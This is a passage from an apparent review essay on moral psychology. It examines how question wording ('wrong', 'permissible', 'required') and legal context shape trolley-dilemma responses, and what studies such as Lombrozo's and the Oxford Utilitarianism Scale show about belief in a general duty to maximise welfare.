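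- wrong: 5.81
- inappropriate: 5.80
- forbidden: 5.59
- blameworthy: 5.45

The largest difference was 0.36 points, and the choice of adjective explained about 2% of the variation. Adding "morally" lowered the average rating from 5.76 to 5.57. The effects were larger for disgusting eating habits. There, "morally" lowered condemnation by 0.72 points, and ratings for "forbidden" were about 0.6 to 0.7 points below those for "wrong" and "inappropriate". O'Hara and colleagues call the influence of wording "negligible" and conclude that researchers can legitimately compare experiments that used different words.

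In trolley cases, the data mostly suggest that it matters little which word of condemnation is used. The adjective had no significant overall effect on ratings of the three trolley stories, while the order of the stories moved the average by 1.17 points. In the switch case alone, O'Hara and colleagues' figures average 3.8 for "wrong", 3.7 for "forbidden", 3.4 for "blameworthy" and 3.3 for "inappropriate", a spread that could easily be chance. If they had asked yes or no questions, an average difference of 0.36 points would have changed the share of yes answers by about 6 percentage points at most, compared with Sheskin and Baumard's gap of 34 percentage points between "acceptable" and "required".

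In one exception, people who read the switch case first rated pushing the man off the footbridge 5.53 on average for "wrong" but only 3.98 for "blameworthy", on opposite sides of the midpoint. This may be a fluke, because "morally blameworthy" averaged 5.12 and only about 36 people were in the "blameworthy" group.

O'Hara and colleagues' conclusion goes too far in another way, because all four adjectives they tested express disapproval. They thought people were unlikely to answer very differently for "another related term", but they did not test "required", "should" or "best", and they recommend that others do so.

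Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object that O'Hara and colleagues treated a small difference as no difference, when most effects in the social sciences are small. They gave 660 people on Mechanical Turk one sacrificial dilemma in three versions. The sacrifice was legal in one version and carried a four-year prison sentence in another, and the third didn't mention the law. Participants used all six terms listed in the method section, though the abstract refers to seven. They judged whether the sacrifice was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should make it, and whether it was the best action. On each seven-point scale, a higher number meant stronger condemnation.

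Participants judged the sacrifice more harshly when the question used "should" or "best action" than when it used any of the other four terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal don't report the average for each term, so the size of the difference is unclear, but it was probably small. Adding the term to their statistical model improved its fit by 25 on a chi-square measure, whereas adding legal status improved it by 955. When they analysed the answers by dilemma instead of by participant, adding the term alone did not significantly improve the fit.

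They suggest that "should" and "best" draw attention to the act's utilitarian character, and that people then condemn it to avoid looking cold. Moral minimalism could explain this result, and Bahník and colleagues' similar finding, without assuming any concern for reputation, since someone who thinks the sacrifice is optional can deny both that it is wrong and that the agent should make it.

### The law

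Whether the sacrifice was legal made a much larger difference. Condemnation averaged 3.35 when the sacrifice was legal, 3.90 when the story didn't mention the law, and 4.37 when the sacrifice was a crime. Legal status mattered for all six terms, although Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal had expected it to matter for "impermissible", which sounds like a legal word, and not for "wrong". It explained 3.1% of the variation for "impermissible" and between 1.5% and 1.8% for the others, but this difference between terms was not significant in the analysis by dilemma.

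*Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments in which 1,053 participants judged acts such as burning a flag or abandoning a shopping cart in fictitious countries. People rated the same act as more wrong when it was illegal, even if the law came from a totalitarian government. The effect disappeared only when the law conflicted with local opinion.

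Asking whether turning the trolley is "wrong" instead of "permissible" therefore doesn't stop participants from considering the law. Sheskin and Baumard don't specify in their story whether John could go to prison for throwing the switch, and participants who assume that he could will probably judge him more harshly.

### Before and after the decision

The clearest sign of a gap between "permissible" and "not wrong" in the switch case comes from Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*. They asked some participants whether it was permissible to switch the train, and 65% said it was. They told others what the agent had decided and asked whether that decision was morally wrong. If "wrong" were the opposite of "permissible", about 35% would have called switching wrong, but according to Malle's later review, 49% did. If the two groups had the same views,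 at least 14% of people would call switching both permissible and wrong, since 65 and 49 add up to 114.

The groups were small, however. The two experiments had 316 participants in total, some of whom judged a robot instead of a human. With 40 people answering each question, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The timing also differed, since people can only condemn a decision after somebody has made it. Malle thinks "permissible" normally applies to future acts and "wrong" to past ones, and that O'Hara and colleagues found so little difference partly because they described every act as already done. Murray and colleagues reply that their stories were also about past acts, and that people still distinguished the two words.

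Most participants who judged permissibility pointed to good or bad consequences, while those who judged wrongness more often mentioned norms and what the agent had in mind.

How long people think may also matter. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, 584 Americans answered yes or no questions about 240 acts. Different groups judged whether an act was morally acceptable, okay, something others would approve of, something people should allow, or something the person should do. For the 48 immoral acts, the average correlation between answers to different questions was .83 when people answered in about a second and a half, but only .23 when they took longer. Part of the drop may be a statistical artefact, because if people who take longer say no to nearly every immoral act, their answers vary too little to correlate strongly. But if hurried participants do distinguish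 less between the words, experiments with many of them will make "acceptable" and "should" look more alike than they are.

### What 70% "acceptable" could mean

Participants who say it is acceptable for John to throw the switch may understand "acceptable" in several ways, and each meaning is consistent with different views.

| What "acceptable" means to the participant | What the participant could still think |
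|---|---|
| John would do nothing wrong | he must throw the switch, or he may do either |
| John is within his rights | throwing it is wrong, but it is his decision |
| nobody should blame John | throwing it is wrong, but excusable |
| throwing it is the right thing to do | he must throw it, or it is better but optional |

The second reading suits Murray and colleagues' stories better than the trolley. Their characters decide about their own seat, lawn, water or body, whereas John decides whether another man lives. Murray and colleagues remark that nobody is entitled to kill a person, and speculate that turning the trolley might be right and yet impermissible. Participants who agree, and who take "acceptable" to mean "within his rights", would say no, so the 70% would understate how many people think turning is right. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite a 2015 experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman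 in which more people said the trolley *should* be diverted than said diverting it was permissible. That result makes sense if some people take "permissible" to mean that John has a right to do it, or that the law allows it, but not if the word means "not wrong".

Rights may matter more to judgments about leaving the switch alone. Murray and colleagues' participants called the kind choices optional but rated the unkind choices, which were mostly failures to do the kind thing, on the wrong side of neutral. Similarly, a participant in Sheskin and Baumard's study could say that John isn't required to throw the switch, meaning that nobody can demand it of him, and still think it wrong of him to let five people die. If many participants thought this, the 36% who said "required" would understate support for the utilitarian verdict that not turning the trolley is wrong. The only direct evidence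 is against this. In Malle and colleagues' experiment, just 15% of participants called it wrong not to switch.

On the blame reading, the 70% would overstate how many people think that turning the trolley isn't wrong. Malle's review describes blame as depending on much more than the act, including the agent's reasons and what the agent could have foreseen or done instead. A participant who thinks that John must not kill the workman might still excuse a frightened stranger with seconds to decide. If at least 14 of every 65 people who say "permissible" think that turning the trolley is wrong, as the small experiment above implies, then at most about 55% of Sheskin and Baumard's participants thought that it wasn't wrong. But few people can have meant that John is blameless, since Malle and colleagues report that participants generally found the sacrifice permissible for a human but blamed the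 person more for making it than for doing nothing.

If "acceptable" means "the right thing to do", 70% of participants favour turning the trolley, and the 34% who call it acceptable but wouldn't call it required think it is better but optional. "Not wrong" is a weaker claim than "right", though, and people seem to consider different things when they judge each. The psychologist Douglas Navarick asked people to rate sacrifices on separate scales for "morally right" and "morally wrong". Ratings of rightness depended more on whether the people saved were strangers, cousins or the participant's own children, while ratings of wrongness depended more on whether the person killed was a firefighter or a bank robber.

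### A more careful question

An experimenter who wants to know whether people accept the utilitarian verdict can leave out "acceptable", "appropriate" and "required", and ask about both options with the same word:

- Would it be morally wrong for John to throw the switch?
- Would it be morally wrong for John to leave the switch alone?

People can be asked whether it would be wrong for John to maximise welfare, and then whether it would be wrong for him not to. A strict utilitarian answers no and then yes, a strict deontologist yes and then no, and a minimalist no to both. Someone who thinks John will do wrong whatever he does can answer yes to both, which the usual formats don't allow. Each question should include a "not sure" option, so that undecided people aren't counted as minimalists.

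The story should also say that John hasn't acted yet, that the law allows either choice, and that his only aim is for as few people as possible to die. Without the last detail, if Murray and colleagues are right, people asked about wrongness will judge what sort of person would throw the switch. The experimenter should ask separately whether John is entitled to stand aside and whether anyone should blame him.

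"Should" can be ambiguous even with "morally" in front of it. Murray and colleagues discuss an earlier study whose participants said that a person on crutches should not help someone who has fallen, but that helping would be okay. They probably meant that helping would be unwise. Asking which option is better is clearer. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* asked which of two options was "morally better", partly to steer people away from legal and conventional considerations. That question can't show whether people think the worse option is wrong, but together with the two questions about wrongness it would identify those who think that neither choice is wrong and that throwing the switch is better.

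## Whether people accept a general duty to do the most good

Someone who says it would be wrong for John to leave the switch alone agrees with utilitarianism about one case. But utilitarianism covers every choice people make, including whether to lie, how to spend a salary and whether to give a kidney to a stranger. To find out whether people believe it, researchers have to ask about general principles, or about many kinds of choice.

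### Never, permissible or obligatory

Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, most of them undergraduates at Berkeley, for their position on lying, assassination, torture, murder, stealing and forced sterilisation. They had to ignore the law and choose one of three answers about each act:

- it is never permissible
- it is permissible if it will do more good than bad
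- it is obligatory if it will do more good than bad

These match the three views of the trolley sacrifice, except that each answer covers a whole kind of act.

Lombrozo scored the answers 0, 1 and 2. Because no other scores are possible, the average and the standard deviation together determine how many people gave each answer. If *p* is the share who chose "permissible" and *o* the share who chose "obligatory", the average score is *p* + 2*o*. The average of the squared scores is *p* + 4*o*, which also equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared average. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

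*o* = (standard deviation² + average² − average) ÷ 2

For example, the men averaged .65 on assassination with a standard deviation of .63, so about 8.5% of them called it obligatory when it does more good than bad. Lombrozo reports means and standard deviations for men and women on the three acts where their answers differed. Combining the sexes gives the following shares, which could be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

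| Act | Never permissible | Permissible if it does more good | Obligatory if it does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Torture | 71% | 26% | 2% |
| Murder | 67% | 32% | 1% |

Even among the people who allowed exceptions, very few thought anyone would have to make one. Sheskin and Baumard's 36% for "required" is far higher, but "murder" and "torture" name acts that people already condemn, and many people who would turn the trolley wouldn't call that murder.

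The three answers don't fit every view. Suppose a lie would do slightly more good than bad, but telling the truth would do much more good. A utilitarian would call the lie forbidden, so they could accept the "obligatory" answer only by reading it as a comparison with not lying. Someone who would allow torture to save a thousand people but not to save two can't comfortably choose any of the answers. They may have said "never" or "permissible", so the figures for those two answers are uncertain. The low figures for "obligatory" are less uncertain, because few undergraduates are likely to have rejected that answer for the utilitarian's reason.

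Piazza and Sousa (2014), in *Religiosity, political orientation, and consequentialist moral thinking*, asked much the same question. They found that CRT scores were linked to "permissible" answers but not to "obligatory" ones, as we would expect if "obligatory" answers were as rare as in Lombrozo's sample.

Piazza and Sousa found that religious people and political conservatives were more reluctant to let good results justify a range of wrongs, even after controlling for how easily people feel disgust. A second study ruled out the explanation that these groups care less about welfare. In a third, these groups were more likely to call harmless taboo-breaking impermissible rather than "discretionary", meaning up to the person concerned. *Everything that I command you, you shall be careful to do*, a later paper, describes a related finding that religious people tend to explain why an act is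 wrong by citing a rule, such as the rule against breaking contracts, rather than the harm it does.

According to PsyPost's *Liberals and conservatives approach moral judgments in fundamentally different ways* (2013), a news article about the research, the studies had 688 participants in total, and liberals "consistently invoked consequentialist ethics". The claim about liberals is too strong if most of them chose "permissible". Someone who thinks lying is allowed when it does more good than bad has rejected an absolute rule against lying, but a consequentialist also has to say when lying is required.

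Religion may also help explain the link with the CRT. Baron and colleagues found that people who believe that morality comes from God and that thinking cannot help us understand it tend to give fewer utilitarian answers and to value open-minded thinking less.

### How well principles predict trolley judgments

Lombrozo's participants also judged one or both of two trolley cases, rating from 1 to 6 how permissible it was for David to switch a train to a side track or for Fred to push a man off a footbridge. People whose general answers were more consequentialist found the sacrifices more permissible, but only slightly. The correlation was .22 for the switch and .17 for the footbridge among those who judged one case, and .36 and .25 among those who judged both, so general principles account for 3% to 13% of the variation in these ratings. Half the participants judged the trolley cases before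 stating their principles, and the order made no difference, so they were probably not adjusting one set of answers to match the other.

The answers about murder predicted trolley judgments less well than the average of all six answers did, although murder seems the most relevant of the acts. This makes sense if people don't think of David as a murderer and so don't apply a principle about murder to him.

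Lombrozo called the 196 people who averaged at least half a point "consequentialists" and the other 140 "deontologists". When the two cases appeared side by side, only the consequentialists moved their ratings closer together. Anyone who judged purely by the number of deaths would rate the two cases the same, but only 38% of the consequentialists did so, compared with 26% of the deontologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

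The label "consequentialist" also covers people who aren't consequentialists. Someone who says that lying, stealing and assassination are permissible when they do more good than bad, but that the other three acts never are, is a minimalist about the first three and an absolutist about the rest, and averages exactly half a point. Few people chose "obligatory" for the acts in the table, so the score mostly measures how willing people are to allow exceptions. Lombrozo therefore showed that people who permit more in general also permit more in trolley cases. Answers about punishing David for *failing* to switch the train might show whether people who believe in a general duty also hold him to it, but these were not reported.

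### Working backwards from a verdict

Many experimenters have treated a verdict on a trolley case as a sign of a general moral outlook. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, argue that a single verdict can't support this inference. Many different sets of moral beliefs can lead to the same verdict, and people with the same general beliefs can reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about the facts. We can be confident that the philosopher Peter Singer accepts utilitarianism because he has set it out in many books and articles. Most other people probably have what they call "a messy collection of fairly specific moral rules and considerations".

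On their view, researchers need to know which judgment a person is making, for what reason, and what general principle, if any, lies behind it. The ambiguity of "appropriate" already makes it unclear which judgment a person is making. Suppose one person accepts turning the trolley because they think we must always maximise welfare, and another because they think we may redirect a threat onto fewer people. They give the same answer here but would disagree about the footbridge case and about most everyday choices.

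Some of the dilemmas in use could not show whether people hold a utilitarian principle. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas from Greene's early brain-scanning research. The philosophers judged that only 45% of one group and 48% of the other set the best overall result against a duty. In one of the others, a young architect considers pushing a hated boss off a building to be rid of him, which neither a utilitarian nor a deontologist would recommend.

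Kahane later added that rejecting one rule isn't a step towards utilitarianism, because everybody rejects some rules. Liberals reject rules about sexual purity, and libertarians reject rules about how wealth should be shared, but a utilitarian rejects every rule that prevents the best result. Someone who kills to save five people may still think that lying is always wrong, or that property rights are sacred.

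People who accept the sacrifice may still have a general concern for welfare, but this argument shows that researchers have to look for it in other choices.

### Accepting sacrifices and caring about strangers

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, looked for evidence of such a duty in four online studies with between 190 and 283 American participants each. All four used cases like the footbridge, in which the agent has to kill somebody directly. If accepting the sacrifice expressed a general commitment to maximising welfare, people who accepted it should also be more generous to distant strangers. The table shows the correlations. A positive figure means that people who accepted more sacrifices scored higher.

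| Study | What the researchers measured | Correlation with accepting sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | psychopathic tendencies | .29 |
| 1 | finding dishonest business conduct acceptable | .25 |
| 2 | giving away more of an imaginary $100 bonus | −.12 |
| 2 | identifying with all of humanity | −.10 |
| 2 | believing that only self-interested acts are rational | .16 |
| 3 | accepting duties to people in poor countries and future generations | .03 |
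| 4 | thinking it wrong not to choose the greater good over oneself, family or country | .04 |

The figure for identifying with humanity and the last two figures are not statistically significant. With 232 people in the fourth study, the true correlation probably lies between −.09 and .17, so any link with concern for the greater good is likely to be weak. Participants also accepted more sacrifices when they themselves were among the people saved, which shouldn't matter to someone who counts everybody equally. Kahane and colleagues suggest that most people who accept the sacrifice are relying on the ordinary idea that it is better to save more lives, other things being equal. Someone can hold this idea without accepting that they should kill 50 people to save 51.

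However, the last two rows compare different questions. For the sacrifices, participants rated how wrong it would be to make them, which is a question about permission. For the greater good, they rated how wrong it would be *not* to choose it, or whether people have a duty to choose it, which are questions about requirement. Here is how people with four different views would answer both kinds of question about the footbridge case and about a choice between buying a car and giving the money to charity.

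| View | How wrong is it to push the man? | How wrong is it to buy the car? |
|---|---|---|
| we must always maximise welfare | not at all | very |
| we may kill one to save five and may give, but needn't do either | not at all | not at all |
| we must never kill but must give generously | very | very |
| we must never kill and needn't give | very | not at all |

People with the second view are consistent minimalists, who think maximising welfare is optional in both cases. Yet they weaken the correlation as much as someone who cares about the five but not the poor. A fairer comparison would use ratings of how wrong it is to leave the man on the bridge and let the five die. People who condemn that might also condemn buying the car.

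The averages suggest that the fourth view was the most common. Participants gave the sacrifices an average wrongness rating of 4.95 and the choices against the greater good only 1.86, presumably on the seven-point scale that the same researchers used later. Many ratings of those choices were near the bottom of the scale, so they varied little, which also keeps correlations low.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) defended the older research in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They replied in part that they call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy, and never meant that participants believed in utilitarianism. In this sense, a person can make a utilitarian judgment whether or not they think the sacrifice is required.

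The rest of their reply is empirical. When they treated accepting and rejecting the sacrifice as opposites, they reproduced many of Kahane and colleagues' results. When they used process dissociation to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to harm, antisocial people had less aversion to harm but no more concern for outcomes. They also found evidence that sacrificial judgments partly express a moral concern to minimise harm. This is a good reason not to regard people who accept the sacrifice as callous in general. But someone who wants to minimise harm can still think that nobody is required to kill to do so.

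### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure people's general outlook. They started with more than 90 statements, asked 11 philosophers, including Singer, to review them, and tested the remaining 77 on 960 Americans. Statistical analysis reduced these to nine. Five concern impartial beneficence, or helping everyone equally even at great personal sacrifice, and four concern instrumental harm, or hurting some people to benefit more. Participants rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The table gives shortened versions of the statements and the moral term that each one uses.

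| Group | Statement | Moral term |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | giving up a leg to save someone's life | "morally required" |
| Beneficence | giving a kidney to someone with kidney failure | "should feel obliged" |
| Beneficence | caring about all people's well-being equally | "should" |
| Beneficence | failing to help, compared with actively harming | "just as wrong" |
| Beneficence | keeping money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal | "morally wrong" |
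| Harm | harming an innocent person to help several others | "morally right" |
| Harm | using political oppression briefly for people's overall well-being | "should" |
| Harm | torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb killing hundreds | "permissible" |
| Harm | letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more | "sometimes", "morally necessary" |

The beneficence statements are nearly all about duties, while the harm statements mix duty and permission. A minimalist could accept that torture is permissible in the bomb case but deny that anyone is required to give up a leg. An opponent of utilitarianism could also accept the torture claim, because saving hundreds of lives may justify overriding a right without creating a duty to do so. Kahane and colleagues defend the variety of terms by citing O'Hara and colleagues' finding that wording hardly matters, but that finding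 covers only terms of condemnation, not the difference between "permissible" and "required".

Few people scored high. In the original sample and a second sample of 282, these were the results:

| | Beneficence | Harm | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.75, 3.65 | 3.37, 3.31 | 3.58, 3.50 |
| Scored above the midpoint | 39%, 35% | 27%, 24% | 28%, 26% |
| Scored 5 or more | 16%, 16% | 9%, 5% | 5%, 4% |

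People agreed more with the statements about beneficence, even though those use stronger moral terms. They seem more willing to accept a duty to make a sacrifice themselves than to approve of imposing one on somebody else.

The two halves of the scale were barely correlated (.04 and .14). Kahane and colleagues conclude that ordinary people have two separate tendencies that only utilitarian theory joins together. The mixture of "may" and "must" could partly explain the low correlations, but it can't easily explain why the two halves relate so differently to personality. People who scored higher on beneficence tended to have more empathic concern (r = .33) and identify more with humanity (r = .33), while those who scored higher on harm tended to have less of both (r = −.16 and −.19) and more psychopathic tendencies (r = .30). Religious people also tended to score higher on beneficence. Together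 with Piazza and Sousa's results, this suggests that religious people often accept demanding duties to help others but refuse to break moral rules for the sake of a better result.

In the second sample, unlike in the 2014 studies, people who accepted more sacrifices also scored higher on beneficence (r = .21), which Kahane and colleagues hadn't expected. One explanation they consider is that people who give a low wrongness rating may think the sacrifice is merely permissible or may think it is required. They expect only the judgment that it is required to be specifically linked to instrumental harm.

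Participants also read a long statement of utilitarianism, including the sentence "An act that doesn't maximize welfare in this way is morally wrong." Agreement with the whole statement correlated .37 with beneficence and .16 with harm. The statement is the most direct measure of whether people accept a general duty, but it also includes the claims that animals count, that family has no priority and that it is always right to break a rule for a better outcome, and people may have disagreed because of any one of these.

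Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that their scale doesn't directly measure belief in a duty to maximise. They say that measuring it would require asking whether people would sacrifice one person to save two, or 20 to save 21, as well as one to save five. Even then, researchers wouldn't know whether people accept the duty, since someone could think every such trade permissible but none required.

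### Philosophers' answers

Kahane and colleagues also gave the scale to 81 graduate students and academics who work on ethics. The participants' scores on its two halves correlated at .75, and those who rated themselves more utilitarian scored higher on both. So a person can hold the two parts together as a single view. Recruitment probably strengthened the correlation, because the researchers deliberately approached some groups that lean towards utilitarianism and others that lean against it, which left fewer people in the middle.

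Studying philosophy may make people's views more coherent, or it may attract people whose views are already coherent. Participants' scores were unrelated to how many years they had spent in philosophy. This fits the second explanation, though students could also have settled their views early in their training.

Conway and colleagues also studied philosophers and found that utilitarians and other consequentialists were especially likely to endorse sacrifices. This confirms that the dilemmas distinguish utilitarian philosophers from others to some extent, but endorsing a sacrifice doesn't show that someone is a utilitarian. In a survey of 931 philosophers that Kahane and colleagues cite, 23.6% favoured or leaned towards consequentialism. If all of these would turn the trolley and half of the others would too, then about 62% of the philosophers would turn it, and only 38% of that group would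 be consequentialists. The inference would be even weaker for the general public, where fewer people hold any such theory.

### Whether costly help is a duty

Utilitarianism differs from commonsense morality at least as much in the sacrifices it requires as in the harm it permits. It requires people to help strangers until helping more would reduce their own welfare by more than it would increase that of others. Kahane describes commonsense morality as requiring people only to do enough, which is usually far less than they could do.

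The average rating of 1.86 in the fourth of the 2014 studies fits this description. The choices included buying a car or a new mobile phone instead of donating the money, enjoying a comfortable life instead of giving away large sums, and saving one's mother instead of an important peacemaker. Participants hardly condemned any of these choices, just as Jaquet and Cova's participants were reluctant to condemn people who keep their fortunes.

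People can think it is good to give without thinking it is wrong to refuse. Participants in studies by Kahane and colleagues said they would donate an average of $36 from an imagined $100 bonus in one study and $30 in another. When the bonus was real, and worth up to a dollar, participants gave away about a third of it, though 41% gave nothing. But these donations don't show whether people felt obliged to give, and the size of the real donations was not significantly related to what people thought it wrong not to do.

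Support for such a duty looks stronger on the scale, where more than a third of participants scored above the midpoint on beneficence. This may be because the scale's statements are more abstract. Someone can agree that it is wrong to keep money they don't really need and still think they need their car. Kahane and colleagues remark that promoting everyone's happiness sounds attractive until people see how much impartiality and self-sacrifice it demands.

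In his best-known argument, from 1972, Singer tries to bring people's practice into line with the principle. He argues that if it is wrong to let a child drown in front of you when you could save the child with little sacrifice, it is also wrong not to give money that would save children far away. In the third of the 2014 studies, participants judged whether it is wrong not to save the drowning child before judging whether it is wrong not to donate. Someone could answer yes to both without being a utilitarian, because a duty to help when it takes little sacrifice doesn't settle whether there is a duty to help when it takes a lot.

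Questions about a single gift can't distinguish people who think giving is always optional from people who think we have a limited duty to give, but asking about different amounts would. According to Kahane and colleagues, the median yearly donation in the UK is £168, while a tenth of the median salary would be about £2,700. People who think giving is optional would say that it isn't wrong to give nothing. People who believe in a limited duty would say that giving nothing is wrong but stopping at some modest sum is not. A utilitarian would say that it is wrong to stop as long as giving more would do more good than keeping the money.

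Cases in which the agent must make a sacrifice also distinguish two groups that give the same answer in trolley cases. Frowe agrees with utilitarians that John must throw the switch, but she thinks people needn't make unreasonable sacrifices, so he needn't give up a leg to save a stranger. The Turkish study that asked about both charity and trolleys found only a weak link between the two sets of answers. At least some of the people who say that John is required to throw the switch therefore probably agree with Frowe rather than with utilitarians.
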